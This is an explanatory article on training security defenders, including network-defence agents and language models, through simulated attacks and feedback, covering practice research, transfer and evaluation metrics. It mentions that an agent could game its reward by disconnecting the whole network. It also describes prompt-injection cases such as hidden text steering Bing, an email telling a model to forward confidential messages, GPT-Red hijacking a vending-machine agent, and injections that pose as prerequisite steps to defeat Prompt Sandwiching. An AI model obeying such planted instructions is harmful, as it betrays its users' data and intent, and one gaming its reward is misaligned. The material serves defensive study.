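# Training security defenders and AI systems with simulated attacks and feedback

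## What does it mean to train a defender by simulation?

Organisations that expect attacks on their computer systems rehearse by staging an attack, letting the defender respond, showing the defender how the response turned out, and staging the attack again. The defender may be a security analyst, a whole team, or a program that watches a network and contains intrusions on its own. It may also be a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which encounters hostile text in the web pages and emails it reads. People have trained this way for decades, but software has done so for a much shorter time. For all of these defenders, a response that works in rehearsal may be slow or wrong when the attack is real and new.

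Suppose an analyst is practicing on a simulated attack, with a colleague playing the intruder. An alert shows a file server exchanging unusual amounts of data with a workstation in the accounts department. She disconnects the server because it has more warnings, but the intruder controls the workstation and uses a stolen password to reach the payroll system. Meanwhile, the rest of the staff lose access to their files. Afterwards, the instructor shows her in the logs that the workstation opened the connection an hour before the server did anything odd. She runs the exercise again, checks which machine acted first, and disconnects the workstation.

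### The training loop

Her exercise has five steps, which recur wherever defenders train on simulated attacks:

1. A scenario puts the defender in front of an attack.
2. The defender responds.
3. A person or a program scores the response against what a good one would have achieved.
4. The defender receives feedback, which may be the bare score or an explanation of it.
5. The defender changes, so that the next response differs from the last.

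A simulation trains a defender only if the result reaches the defender and changes what the defender does next. If an instructor scores a team but never shares the result, the exercise is a test.

The people or programs that play the attacker in a simulation are called the red team, and the defenders are the blue team. The colours go back to the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union in simulations that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran for the US military. Exercises can also have a white team, which administers them, and a grey team, which supplies the innocent activity of ordinary users. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020) found the plain red-and-blue pairing in 67 per cent of the practice networks it surveyed.

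### People, network agents and language models

For a person or a team, the scenario usually unfolds as a series of messages. *From Paper to Platform* (2024) describes an exercise based on a real attack on its designers' university. The trainees play the university's incident response team, the group that handles security emergencies. The exercise begins with a report of a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. The team then receives many emails from affected employees asking it to act. Each action the team takes can trigger the next event, and so can a failure to act, such as leaving a query unanswered for too long.

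Trainees therefore get some of their feedback during the exercise, by seeing the consequences of their actions. The rest comes in the debrief, when they and their instructors review what happened. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), a literature survey, includes one exercise in which trainees first shared what they had learned, and outside experts then questioned them and evaluated their work. Such careful assessment seems to be rare in published work, since only three papers in the survey dealt with assessing participants at all. If the training changes how trainees work, the result is a new habit, such as an analyst checking which machine acted first. For a team, it can also be a new arrangement, such as written authority to disconnect a server at night without waking a director.

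A network-defence agent is a program that monitors a computer network and acts on its own to contain intrusions. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to pick its next action.

The analyst's exercise, with invented numbers, shows how this works. A simulated network has ten machines. The attacker starts on one of them and takes another at every step. The agent loses one point per step for each machine the attacker controls, and three points for each machine the agent disconnects. Over five steps, an agent that does nothing loses 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 points. An agent that disconnects the infected workstation at once loses 3. An agent that disconnects the uninfected server, and then does nothing more, loses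 18, which is worse than doing nothing at all. Over many runs, the training algorithm makes the agent more likely to disconnect the workstation in similar situations. The score is the only feedback the agent gets, so the choice of penalties matters a great deal. If there were no penalty for disconnecting machines, the agent could get a perfect score by disconnecting the whole network at the first alert.

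Language models face a different sort of attack, called prompt injection. An attacker plants text or images containing instructions in what the model reads, hoping the model will follow them. This can work because the user's request and the contents of a web page reach the model as one stream of text, with nothing that firmly separates instructions from material to read. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) classes prompt injection as social engineering, a category that also includes phishing.

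In 2023, the AI researcher Mark Riedl gave a harmless example of prompt injection. He added a line to his academic profile page asking Microsoft's search engine Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. The text was white on a white background, so human visitors couldn't see it. Bing, which by then used a language model to answer questions, repeated the claim, as the software developer Simon Willison and The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity* reported. Harmful injections work the same way. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions for the model to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies its user wanted.

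To train a model to resist prompt injections, developers plant them in simulated material, give the model an ordinary task that leads it to that material, and grade the result. Anthropic exposes its models to injections in simulated web pages and rewards them for identifying the planted instruction and refusing to comply. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI that rewards the defender both for resisting the attack and for completing its original task. Like the penalty for disconnecting machines, the reward for completing the task discourages defenses that make the system useless, such as refusing to open any email.

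The developer then uses the grade to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In *PIPETTE* (2026), this happens before deployment, when the developer trains the model on contexts that contain injections until it learns to ignore them and finish the user's task. People cannot write enough injections by hand, so developers commonly have a second program write them. At OpenAI, the attacking and defending models train against each other (self-play). The analyst can keep learning during a real incident, while a deployed model's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again. But one update reaches every copy of the model, whereas each new analyst has to start from the beginning.

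### Where defenders practise

The tabletop exercise is the least realistic form of practice. JAMK's *What is a cyber exercise* reproduces a definition in which staff meet in a classroom or in small groups, a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions, and the participants discuss who would do what, without deploying any equipment. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) describes sessions of roughly 90 minutes in which teams handle several incidents at once. Instructors' time goes into preparation and marking, which they traditionally did on paper. Software has made both easier. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports on a platform that branches the scenario according to a team's decisions and, if the exercise is well designed, lets instructors assess the team as soon as it finishes.

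Participants in a tabletop exercise describe their response but don't carry it out. A team can say it would restore the server from a backup, and the discussion moves on whether or not the backup exists. Another criticism, from one paper in the 2024 survey, is that current tabletops do not reflect uncertain, complex problems without obvious solutions.

A simulation replaces the discussion with a software model of the system and its attackers. It is easy to copy and quick to reset, which suits a program that needs thousands of attempts to learn. But the defender can meet only what the modellers thought to include. If every simulated machine carries out commands instantly, the defender gets no practice with one that takes four minutes or never responds.

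An emulation is a copy of a system built from real software on virtual machines, so an attack on it succeeds or fails for much the same reasons as on the original. People and programs practise on such copies in a cyber range, an isolated network that contains the damage. The term "cyber range" also covers networks that use simulation. Of the ranges that Ukwandu and colleagues reviewed, 60 per cent used simulation and 38 per cent emulation. Their review also cites a 2013 survey of 30 ranges by Davis and Magrath, which concluded that emulated ranges train people effectively but become more expensive as they become more complex. Even a good copy usually leaves out the organisation around the real system, including impatient customers and absent administrators.

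In an unannounced test on live systems, the defenders do not know that the attack is an exercise, and the machines, the colleagues and the confusion are all real. If something goes wrong, the damage is real too. Ukwandu and colleagues note that training on operational systems narrows the range of threats a team can face, since the exercise disrupts the business. A red team may prove that it could wipe a database, but it is unlikely to do so. The most realistic setting therefore omits some of the worst attacks, which defenders can practise safely only on a copy of the system.

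### Eligible Receiver 97 and the first cyber ranges

Armed forces practised for surprise attacks long before they had networks to defend. The best-known early test of network defence was Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise the US Defense Department ran in June 1997. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces, using off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, uses declassified documents to reconstruct three phases: attacks on civilian infrastructure, attacks on military command networks, and physical attacks that included the hijacking of a ship by participants playing special forces.

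The phases differed in realism. According to Security Magazine, the attacks on power grids and 911 emergency systems in eight cities were a tabletop game that supplied events for the rest of the exercise, but the red team actually broke into US Pacific Command's computers. An inter-agency blue team had to recommend responses. Keith Abernethy, the red team's targeting chief, later said the blue team was on the run by the third day.

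The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* briefing slides list practice in "no-notice" crisis planning among the exercise's aims. The closing slides describe attempts at the last two steps of the loop. The NSA had given the Defense Information Systems Agency 80 per cent of its list of vulnerabilities, teams were travelling from command to command with technical briefings, and the Joint Staff meant to test its fixes in later exercises. The slides also record a drawback of testing on live systems, which is that systems were still being restored some weeks after the exercise.

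Change on that scale is slow. The department set up its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command, in December 1998, eighteen months after the exercise. In between, before the department had finished fixing the weakness the exercise found, a real incident called SOLAR SUNRISE pointed to it again. In Martelle's account, the existing arrangements could not handle a fast-moving crisis.

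Cyber ranges let the military try attacks without putting working networks at risk. Route Fifty's *DARPA builds Cyber Range to test security measures* (2010) mentions one at Joint Forces Command that had operated since 2006 and hosted more than 100 experiments a year. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted a larger and more automated range because setting up each experiment by hand left less time to run it. According to Tamburello's *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* (2016), DARPA developed the National Cyber Range between 2009 and 2012 and then transferred it to the Defense Department's test organisation. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Selected to Help Engineer National Cyber Range* (2009) announced that one of the seven initial contractors received $7.3 million for the first phase.

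### The problem of transfer

Training in any environment is useful only if it transfers, meaning that practice in one setting improves performance in another. The new setting may be as similar as a second run of the same scenario or as different as a new attack on a real system. Other trades that rely on simulators have this problem too, but in a milder form. A pilot may meet weather that the simulator never produced, but the weather does not depend on what the pilot has practised. Attackers often choose their methods according to what the defender has practised, so a good average in training does not predict later safety as it ordinarily would.

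A defender that has learned to block 99 of the 100 known ways into a system will fail one time in a hundred against an attacker who picks at random, but every time against one who knows which is missing. An attacker who doesn't know can still get in by trying repeatedly, if each attempt takes little time or money. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Anthropic, writing about its own browser agent, calls a 1 per cent success rate for attackers a meaningful risk.

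Training can even hide the gap. Wallace and colleagues warn that collections of known attacks are limited in size, so models quickly overfit, learning the particular patterns in the collection and staying vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. The same could happen to a team that has rehearsed one phishing scenario until it runs smoothly. A hard exercise doesn't guarantee wide coverage either. Abernethy said that his red team in 1997 had played only about 30 per cent of what it could have, so a blue team that learned every lesson from the exercise would still not have faced most of what the red team could do.

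Some developers conclude that they must keep looking for the missing attack themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red team that searches for ways to hijack the company's browser agent, so that engineers can block them before criminals use them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has less faith in the model's own resistance. It regards systems built on language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to focus on limiting what the system can do through fixed controls outside the model.

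Attackers can also practice in simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a trial in which the company's attacking model, GPT-Red, targeted an AI agent that managed a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulated agent that closely mirrored the real one. It refined its attacks on the simulation, then used them on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The practice transferred to the real system, but GPT-Red had trained against a close copy of its opponent, which defenders can seldom do.

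## Why should practice with feedback make responses faster and more reliable?

Psychologists have measured for more than a century how people improve at tasks they repeat, such as telegraphy, cigar making and mental arithmetic. Very few of these tasks involve an opponent, but the results still give good reasons to expect that a defender who rehearses an attack will handle it faster and with fewer mistakes. They also suggest where the benefit should stop.

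### The power law of practice

People who repeat a task take less and less time over it, but each repetition helps less than the one before. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom went through many sets of practice data and concluded that a power function describes the pattern best, a claim that Anglim (2011), in *Strategies in Skill Acquisition*, calls influential. The power law of practice is

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

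where T(1) is the time the first try takes, T(n) is the time the nth try takes, and b is the rate of learning. Suppose a team needs 60 minutes to contain a simulated intrusion the first time, and b is 0.3. On the 10th try it needs 60 × 10^(−0.3), or about 30 minutes, and on the 100th about 15. Every tenfold increase in practice halves the time. The first nine repetitions therefore save half an hour and the next ninety save a quarter of an hour. A team that runs the exercise once a month will reach its 100th try after more than eight years.

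Anderson (1982) proposes that people get faster because practice merges sequences of steps into single steps and builds the necessary facts into them. A beginner has to recall those facts and apply them one at a time. The analyst who disconnected the wrong machine would at first have to remember her instructor's advice, open the logs, find both machines and compare the times. Later she would see at a glance which one acted first. Anderson estimates that reasonable proficiency in any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours of learning and practice, which would be 67 tabletop exercises of 90 minutes each.

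The curve is only an approximation. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) follows people learning a simple assembly task over a long period and attributes one slump to a mismatch between their skill level and the environment they worked in. People also change methods abruptly, which a smooth curve hides. Someone who repeatedly solves the same multiplication problem will eventually remember the answer instead of calculating it, and a separate curve for each method fits that person's times better than one curve for both. A security team might likewise improve more by adopting a new way of searching its logs than by rehearsing the old one fifty more times.

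For defenders, a larger problem is that n counts tries at the same task. If the attacker changes the method, we can't tell from the formula whether the next attack is the team's 101st try or its first. The formula also describes only how long a response takes, and a team can become very quick at a response that no longer works.

### Recognising a situation instead of comparing options

Experience also changes how people choose what to do. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco studied fire commanders in 1986 and found that they usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two when under time pressure. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes the recognition-primed decision model that came from this work. In the model, a commander recognises that the situation resembles one he knows, and this brings an action to mind.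 He imagines carrying it out in the building in front of him. If it would work, he gives the order. If it has a flaw, he adjusts it, or moves on to the next most plausible action if he can't do so easily.

An experienced analyst would handle the workstation in the accounts department in the same way. She recognises the pattern in the logs and first thinks of disconnecting the machine. When she pictures what would follow, she realises that the machine is running payroll, so she blocks its outside connections instead. This is faster than drawing up a list of alternatives, and checking her first idea prevents some errors.

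The method depends on a large stock of remembered situations. Chess masters can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and the fire commanders had built up theirs through more than a decade of experience. Some of that experience was "virtual", which gives some support to training people in simulations. But two or three exercises a year add very little to that stock.

### When to trust a quick judgement

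Kahneman is known for documenting errors in human judgement, while Klein studied experts who get things right. They expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. They conclude that a quick professional judgement deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must contain regular cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what is happening or what an action will achieve. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt and unambiguous feedback.

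Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that would predict it. Confidence doesn't distinguish the two groups, because people feel sure of their intuitions whether or not they come from skill.

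Security work meets the first condition only in part. People can still develop skill against an opponent, and Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare among the environments with valid cues, because better moves win more often even though any one of them may fail. But the cues have to last long enough for someone to learn them. An attacker can reword a phishing email or switch to a new web address in minutes, but can't easily steal data without moving it out of the network. An analyst who has learned to watch for unusual transfers should therefore keep her advantage longer than one who has memorised suspicious addresses, although a patient thief can send the data out slowly enough to look normal.

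Auditors are roughly comparable to security analysts, because both look for things that other people are hiding. Auditors who are expert with hard data such as unpaid invoices may do much less well with indications of fraud, according to Kahneman and Klein, who call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in most professions. If they are right, "experienced analyst" is too broad a description to be useful, since the same person may be excellent at recognising ransomware and poor at spotting a dishonest colleague.

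The second condition is harder to meet, because victims never discover many of the attacks they miss. Suppose an analyst dismisses 100 alerts as harmless, five of them are real attacks, and one of the five comes to light months later. As far as she can tell, she was wrong once in 100 cases. She learns nothing from the four that stay undiscovered, and by the time she hears about the fifth, she has forgotten why she dismissed it.

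Some feedback is misleading. If a defender disconnects a machine and the suspicious traffic stops, she may have removed the intruder, but the traffic would also stop if the intruder had moved to another machine or if the traffic had been harmless all along. Kahneman and Klein use psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments like this, where experience produces wrong intuitions. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them.

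Simulation is a good way to provide feedback that analysts otherwise lack. The red team knows what it did, so later that day an instructor can show the analyst every attack she missed. Simulation is less effective at providing realistic cues, so even quick, clear feedback can teach trainees to rely on cues that are useless outside the exercise. If the red team uses the same tool in every exercise, trainees can learn to spot the tool, which real attackers may never use. Trainees also know that an attack is coming, whereas on an ordinary day nearly every alert is a false alarm.

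The problem remains if a program replaces the analyst. Kahneman and Klein report that simple algorithms often outperform people when cues are weak, largely because algorithms use the cues consistently. But attackers change conditions on purpose, and one of Kahneman and Klein's requirements for relying on an algorithm is that changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete.

### What the studies of feedback found

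A meta-analysis pools many studies by converting their results to a common unit, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If teams without feedback take 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, then a d of 0.4 in favor of feedback means teams with feedback take 54 minutes on average.

Kluger and DeNisi pooled 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996). Feedback improved performance by an average d of 0.41, but in more than a third of cases it made performance worse. Sampling error could not explain the harm, and neither could whether the feedback reported success or failure, since both had similar effects on average. Kluger and DeNisi tentatively propose that feedback helps less as it draws people's attention away from the task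 and towards themselves. For example, telling an analyst "the workstation opened the connection an hour earlier" keeps her attention on the logs, while "you were the slowest in the group" shifts it to herself.

Debriefs have a better record, probably because they involve more than telling people how well they did. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked out some of the lessons themselves instead of just hearing from a coach what they did wrong. They also had to discuss specific events, draw on more than one source of information, and meet to improve, not to be graded. Across 46 samples with 2,136 participants or teams, debriefs improved performance by a d of 0.67. The average session took about 18 minutes.

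Tannenbaum and Cerasoli present this as an improvement of roughly 25 per cent. The figure matches the distance between the 50th and 75th percentiles of the comparison group, so it means an average performer who had a debrief did better than about three quarters of those who had none. It doesn't mean responses became a quarter faster. For the teams that take 60 minutes, a d of 0.67 would save 10 minutes.

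The true effect may be smaller. Without three unusually large results, the average falls to 0.54, and many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random. The d was 0.58 in studies that used objective measures and 1.07 in those that relied on someone's rating. However, Muñoz et al. (2022) report that a later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur found an effect of 0.79. It seems well established that debriefs help, but the exact size of the effect is still uncertain.

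These figures are weak evidence about whether skills learned in simulation transfer to real work. Debriefs worked about equally well in simulated and real settings, but that comparison didn't track whether people debriefed after simulated work later did better at real work. Only six of the 46 samples came from real settings, and 28 of the 46 came from medicine, where the patient is not trying to deceive the doctor.

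Skills also fade without practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled studies of people who had stopped practising and found that they lost more skill the longer the gap lasted, and more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. This is a problem for incident response, which is mostly cognitive and which many teams seldom have to do for real. The power law doesn't account for this decay, since ten exercises give n = 10 whether they are spread over ten weeks or ten years.

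### Near and far transfer

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued in 1901 that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share identical elements. People they trained to judge the areas of rectangles improved less at judging other shapes and sizes. Psychologists now speak of near transfer when the new task closely resembles the old one and far transfer when it doesn't.

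Barnett and Ceci (2002) pointed out in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* that a task can be far from training in content or in context, which includes the place, the time since training, the purpose and the people present. An intrusion might be identical to last spring's exercise but begin at three in the morning eight months later, with no instructor in the room and the company's lawyer on the phone. It would match the training in content but differ from it in almost every other respect.

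An attack on an AI system can be the reverse. The analyst is at her usual desk on an ordinary afternoon, but a prompt injection has made the company's email assistant forward confidential files. Barnett and Ceci also distinguish learning a specific procedure from learning a general principle. If the analyst learned only the procedure of comparing two machines' connection times, she has nothing to compare, but if she learned the principle of looking for the earliest odd event, she will check what the assistant read just before it forwarded the files.

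This is one argument for varying the scenarios, since a trainee who sees the same principle in several attacks is more likely to notice it. The power law provides another. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, each takes 60 minutes to handle at first, b is 0.3, nothing carries over between them, and a team has time for 100 exercises. If the team rehearses one kind 100 times, it will handle that kind in 15 minutes and the other nine in 60. If all ten are equally likely, its average is 55.5 minutes. If it rehearses each kind ten times, it will handle any of them in 30 minutes. Rehearsing only one kind gives a better average only if the chance of meeting that kind is above two thirds, and an attacker who knows what the team has rehearsed will choose something else. Developers of network-defence agents vary the training networks for a similar reason.

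Varied practice makes a team look worse in training, where it might take 30 minutes on its showpiece scenario when it could have managed 15. Beginners may also need some repetition before variety helps them. *Operationalising resilience for disaster medicine practitioners* (Hermelin, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2019) describes a Swedish programme for medical crisis managers that raised the complexity and realism of its sessions step by step. The paper recommends scenarios that resemble real events but differ in how predictable they are. As a case study, it shows that an organisation can train this way, but not that the training works better.

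### Predictions for familiar and new attacks

A team that has practised recently and received good feedback should respond to a familiar kind of attack much faster than an untrained team and make fewer mistakes. Superficial changes, such as a new sender address, should have little effect on its performance if it has learned cues that the attacker can't easily alter.

Hermelin and colleagues distinguish a situational surprise, which people can fit into their current understanding, from a fundamental surprise, which challenges their basic assumptions. A new kind of attack can be a fundamental surprise, and then only part of the training should carry over. Suppose the team originally spent 40 of its 60 minutes working out what was happening and 20 carrying out the response, and that after 100 exercises these times have fallen to about 10 and 5 minutes. If working out what is happening in a new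 attack takes as long as it did at first, but the team can still disconnect machines and reach the right people quickly, the whole response will take about 40 + 5 = 45 minutes, compared with 60 in the first exercise and about 15 in the latest.

Experts may also be better at noticing when a case fits no known pattern, which Kahneman and Klein regard as a sign of real expertise. A doctor who notices this stops and searches for the true diagnosis, and a good analyst would do the same. A trained team should therefore do worst against a new attack that looks like an old one. If an intruder arranges for an innocent workstation to make the first suspicious connection, an analyst who has learned to check which machine acted first will disconnect the wrong one faster than a beginner would.

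## How can one tell whether training carries over to real attacks?

A team that cuts its time on a simulated intrusion from 60 minutes to 15 may have become better at handling intrusions in general, or only at that exercise. To find out which, testers have to change the attack, the attacker or the surroundings and see how much of the improvement remains.

### Five levels of transfer

The analyst who once disconnected the wrong machine could face five tests, each harder than the one before:

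1. The same scenario again: the intruder controls the workstation in accounts, and the file server produces most of the warnings.
2. A new scenario of the same kind: the intruder gets in through a laptop in the sales department and goes after customer records.
3. An adaptive attacker: the red team has studied her habit of checking which machine acted first, and makes an innocent machine act first.
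4. A different environment: she handles the intrusion on another company's network, with unfamiliar tools and colleagues.
5. A real attack that nobody announced.

When an analyst improves on the same scenario, the feedback has had an effect, but she may only be remembering the answer. If she recalls that it was "the workstation", she will be quick without opening a single log. Maennel (2021), in *Advancing Cybersecurity Education through Learning Analytics*, notes that nobody can observe learning directly. Instructors infer it from performance, so it matters a great deal which performance they choose. If the analyst is still fast in a new scenario of the same kind, she has learned a pattern. But the person who wrote that scenario wasn't trying to exploit her habits, so her result shows only how she would do against attackers who know nothing about her.

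An adaptive attacker searches for the cases in which the pattern fails. A defender who withstands such an attacker in one setting may still fail in another, as Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate. VentureBeat reports that attackers failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, they got through 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time by the 200th. The order of these two levels is partly a convention, since a defender could also cope well with an unfamiliar network and then lose to an attacker who had studied it.

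Real attacks come without notice or an instructor, and most of the measurements possible in an exercise are unavailable. Nobody knows for certain when the attack began or how many others the defender missed, and there is no identical but untrained organisation facing the same intruder to compare against. Comparing companies that run exercises with companies that don't is of limited help, because those that pay for exercises probably also pay for better software and more staff.

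### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, the defender faces attacks that testers collected beforehand. These tests are easy to repeat and make it easy to compare defenders. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's language model, treats them as a useful baseline that leaves out what a resourceful attacker would do next. *AgentDojo* (2024), which presents a simulated environment for testing AI agents, warns that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops a specific attack but isn't robust.

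In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence reacts and revises the attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses web page pop-ups that conceal a malicious objective. The attacker gets up to ten rounds against the defended agent. After each round, it reads the agent's responses or the defence's explanations and rewrites the pop-up, but it cannot change the user's task, the agent or the defence. In another variant, the attacker reuses pages refined against a different agent and gets no practice on the target. This is roughly the position of a real attacker who can experiment only on a system similar to the victim's.

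A defence can do well in its designers' tests and still fail against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get forbidden output). The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

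One of the 12, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Fixed attacks against it succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. An automated search then found injections that present the attacker's task as a step the model must complete before it can do what the user asked, and the success rate rose above 95 per cent. Repeating the request doesn't stop these injections, because the attacker's task looks like part of it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap on a small language model, where adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against some of the defences that did best on a fixed benchmark.

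However, an adaptive test can miss weaknesses that a stronger attacker would find. On a selection of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. Testing with the search alone would have made nearly a third of those cases look safe. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can't prove a defence robust, so testers can report only that they tried hard to break it and failed.

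A high success rate in an adaptive test doesn't predict how often criminals will succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and each attempt increases their chance of being noticed.

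### Minutes, misses and false alerts

For people and network-defence agents, the usual measures are the time to detect an attack, the time to contain it, the share of attacks missed, the number of false alerts and the harm from needless disruption. Each can be misleading on its own.

The average time to detect normally covers only the attacks that the defender detected. Suppose one team finds all ten attacks in an exercise, in 40 minutes on average, and another finds the five easy ones in 10 minutes on average and misses the rest. The worse team then appears four times as fast. The time to contain depends on what counts as containment. If disconnecting the compromised workstation is enough, a team can record the attack as contained even though the intruder moved to the payroll system an hour earlier.

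There is a trade-off between missed attacks and false alerts. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines the false-negative rate as the probability that a detector misses an intrusion, and the false-positive rate as the probability that it raises an alarm over something harmless. A detector that raises an alarm at every event has a false-negative rate of zero, but it is useless because its alarms don't distinguish intrusions from harmless events.

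Even when both rates are low, their meaning depends on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are attacks. Take a detector that recognises 95 per cent of attacks (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of harmless events. The probability that an alarm is correct follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alarm) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate. In an exercise half of the events might be attacks, while on an ordinary day it might be one in 1,000. For 100,000 events, the same detector gives these results:

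| | Exercise | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 47,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 1.9% |

An analyst who learned in the exercise to trust the detector's alarms will be wrong 98 times in 100 at work, even though the detector is the same.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated the effect of false alarms in a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion must raise false alarms on no more than one record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it raises them on one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms are genuine. Axelsson believed that staff would soon learn to ignore such a detector, and noted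 that burglars have long preferred to tackle alarm systems in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

The problem grows with the amount of data. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, applied a typical published false-alarm rate of 0.37 per cent to one large network's incoming traffic in 2011 and got about 443,000 false alarms an hour. Since an analyst can examine about 12 alarms an hour, the network would need some 37,000 analysts on duty at any time. This is the worst case, because the calculation treats every packet as a separate event. But the published rates came from test data in which attacks were far too common, making up 40 per cent of one data set.

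Erbacher also objects to accuracy, the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly. On the ordinary day in the table, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9 per cent accurate. The term "false alarm rate" is ambiguous, because some researchers divide the false alarms by all harmless events and others by all alarms. For the detector in the table, the first method gives a rate of 5 per cent and the second gives 98 per cent.

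### Why rewarding speed produces hasty shutdowns

Suppose the analyst can respond to an alarm by disconnecting the machine at once or by investigating for 20 minutes first. A needless disconnection costs the company £500 in lost work, and a 20-minute delay during a real attack costs £10,000. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the investigation itself is free and always gives the right answer.

In the exercise, 950 of every 1,000 alarms are genuine. Disconnecting at once costs £500 for each of the 50 false alarms, or £25,000 in total. Investigating first costs £10,000 for each of the 950 genuine alarms, or £9.5 million, so disconnecting at once is much cheaper. On ordinary days, only about 19 in 1,000 alarms are genuine. Disconnecting at once then costs 981 × £500 = £490,500, while investigating first costs 19 × £10,000 = £190,000. At these rates, disconnecting at once is cheaper only if more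 than about one alarm in 21 is genuine.

Scoring trainees only on the time they take to contain an attack makes this worse. They then do best by disconnecting every machine, as does a network-defence agent that isn't penalised for disconnections. At work, this habit will repeatedly shut down systems the organisation needs, such as payroll.

The obvious remedy is to include harmless events in the exercise and penalize both missed attacks and false alarms. The cost measure in *A Survey on Security Metrics* adds the damage from missed attacks to the cost of operating the detector. If the defender can disconnect machines, the measure also needs to count the disruption this causes. A later section describes a Swedish cyber-range test that scores agents with a cost function. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes building a waiting time into the response, because acting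 on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless.

### Repeated attempts and perfect scores

The usual measure for language models is the attack success rate, which means little unless the tester states what it is a share of, such as single attempts or series of attempts. If each independent attempt has a 4 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.96^10) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 98 per cent chance in a hundred. An attacker normally needs only one success, which is why *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) calls for testing each defence against a broad set of attacks.

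Attempts are often not independent. If a model always falls for an attack in 4 per cent of scenarios and never in the others, repeating the attack within a scenario does not help, and the attacker still succeeds in only 4 per cent of them. But an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, so the overall chance of success can rise faster than the formula predicts.

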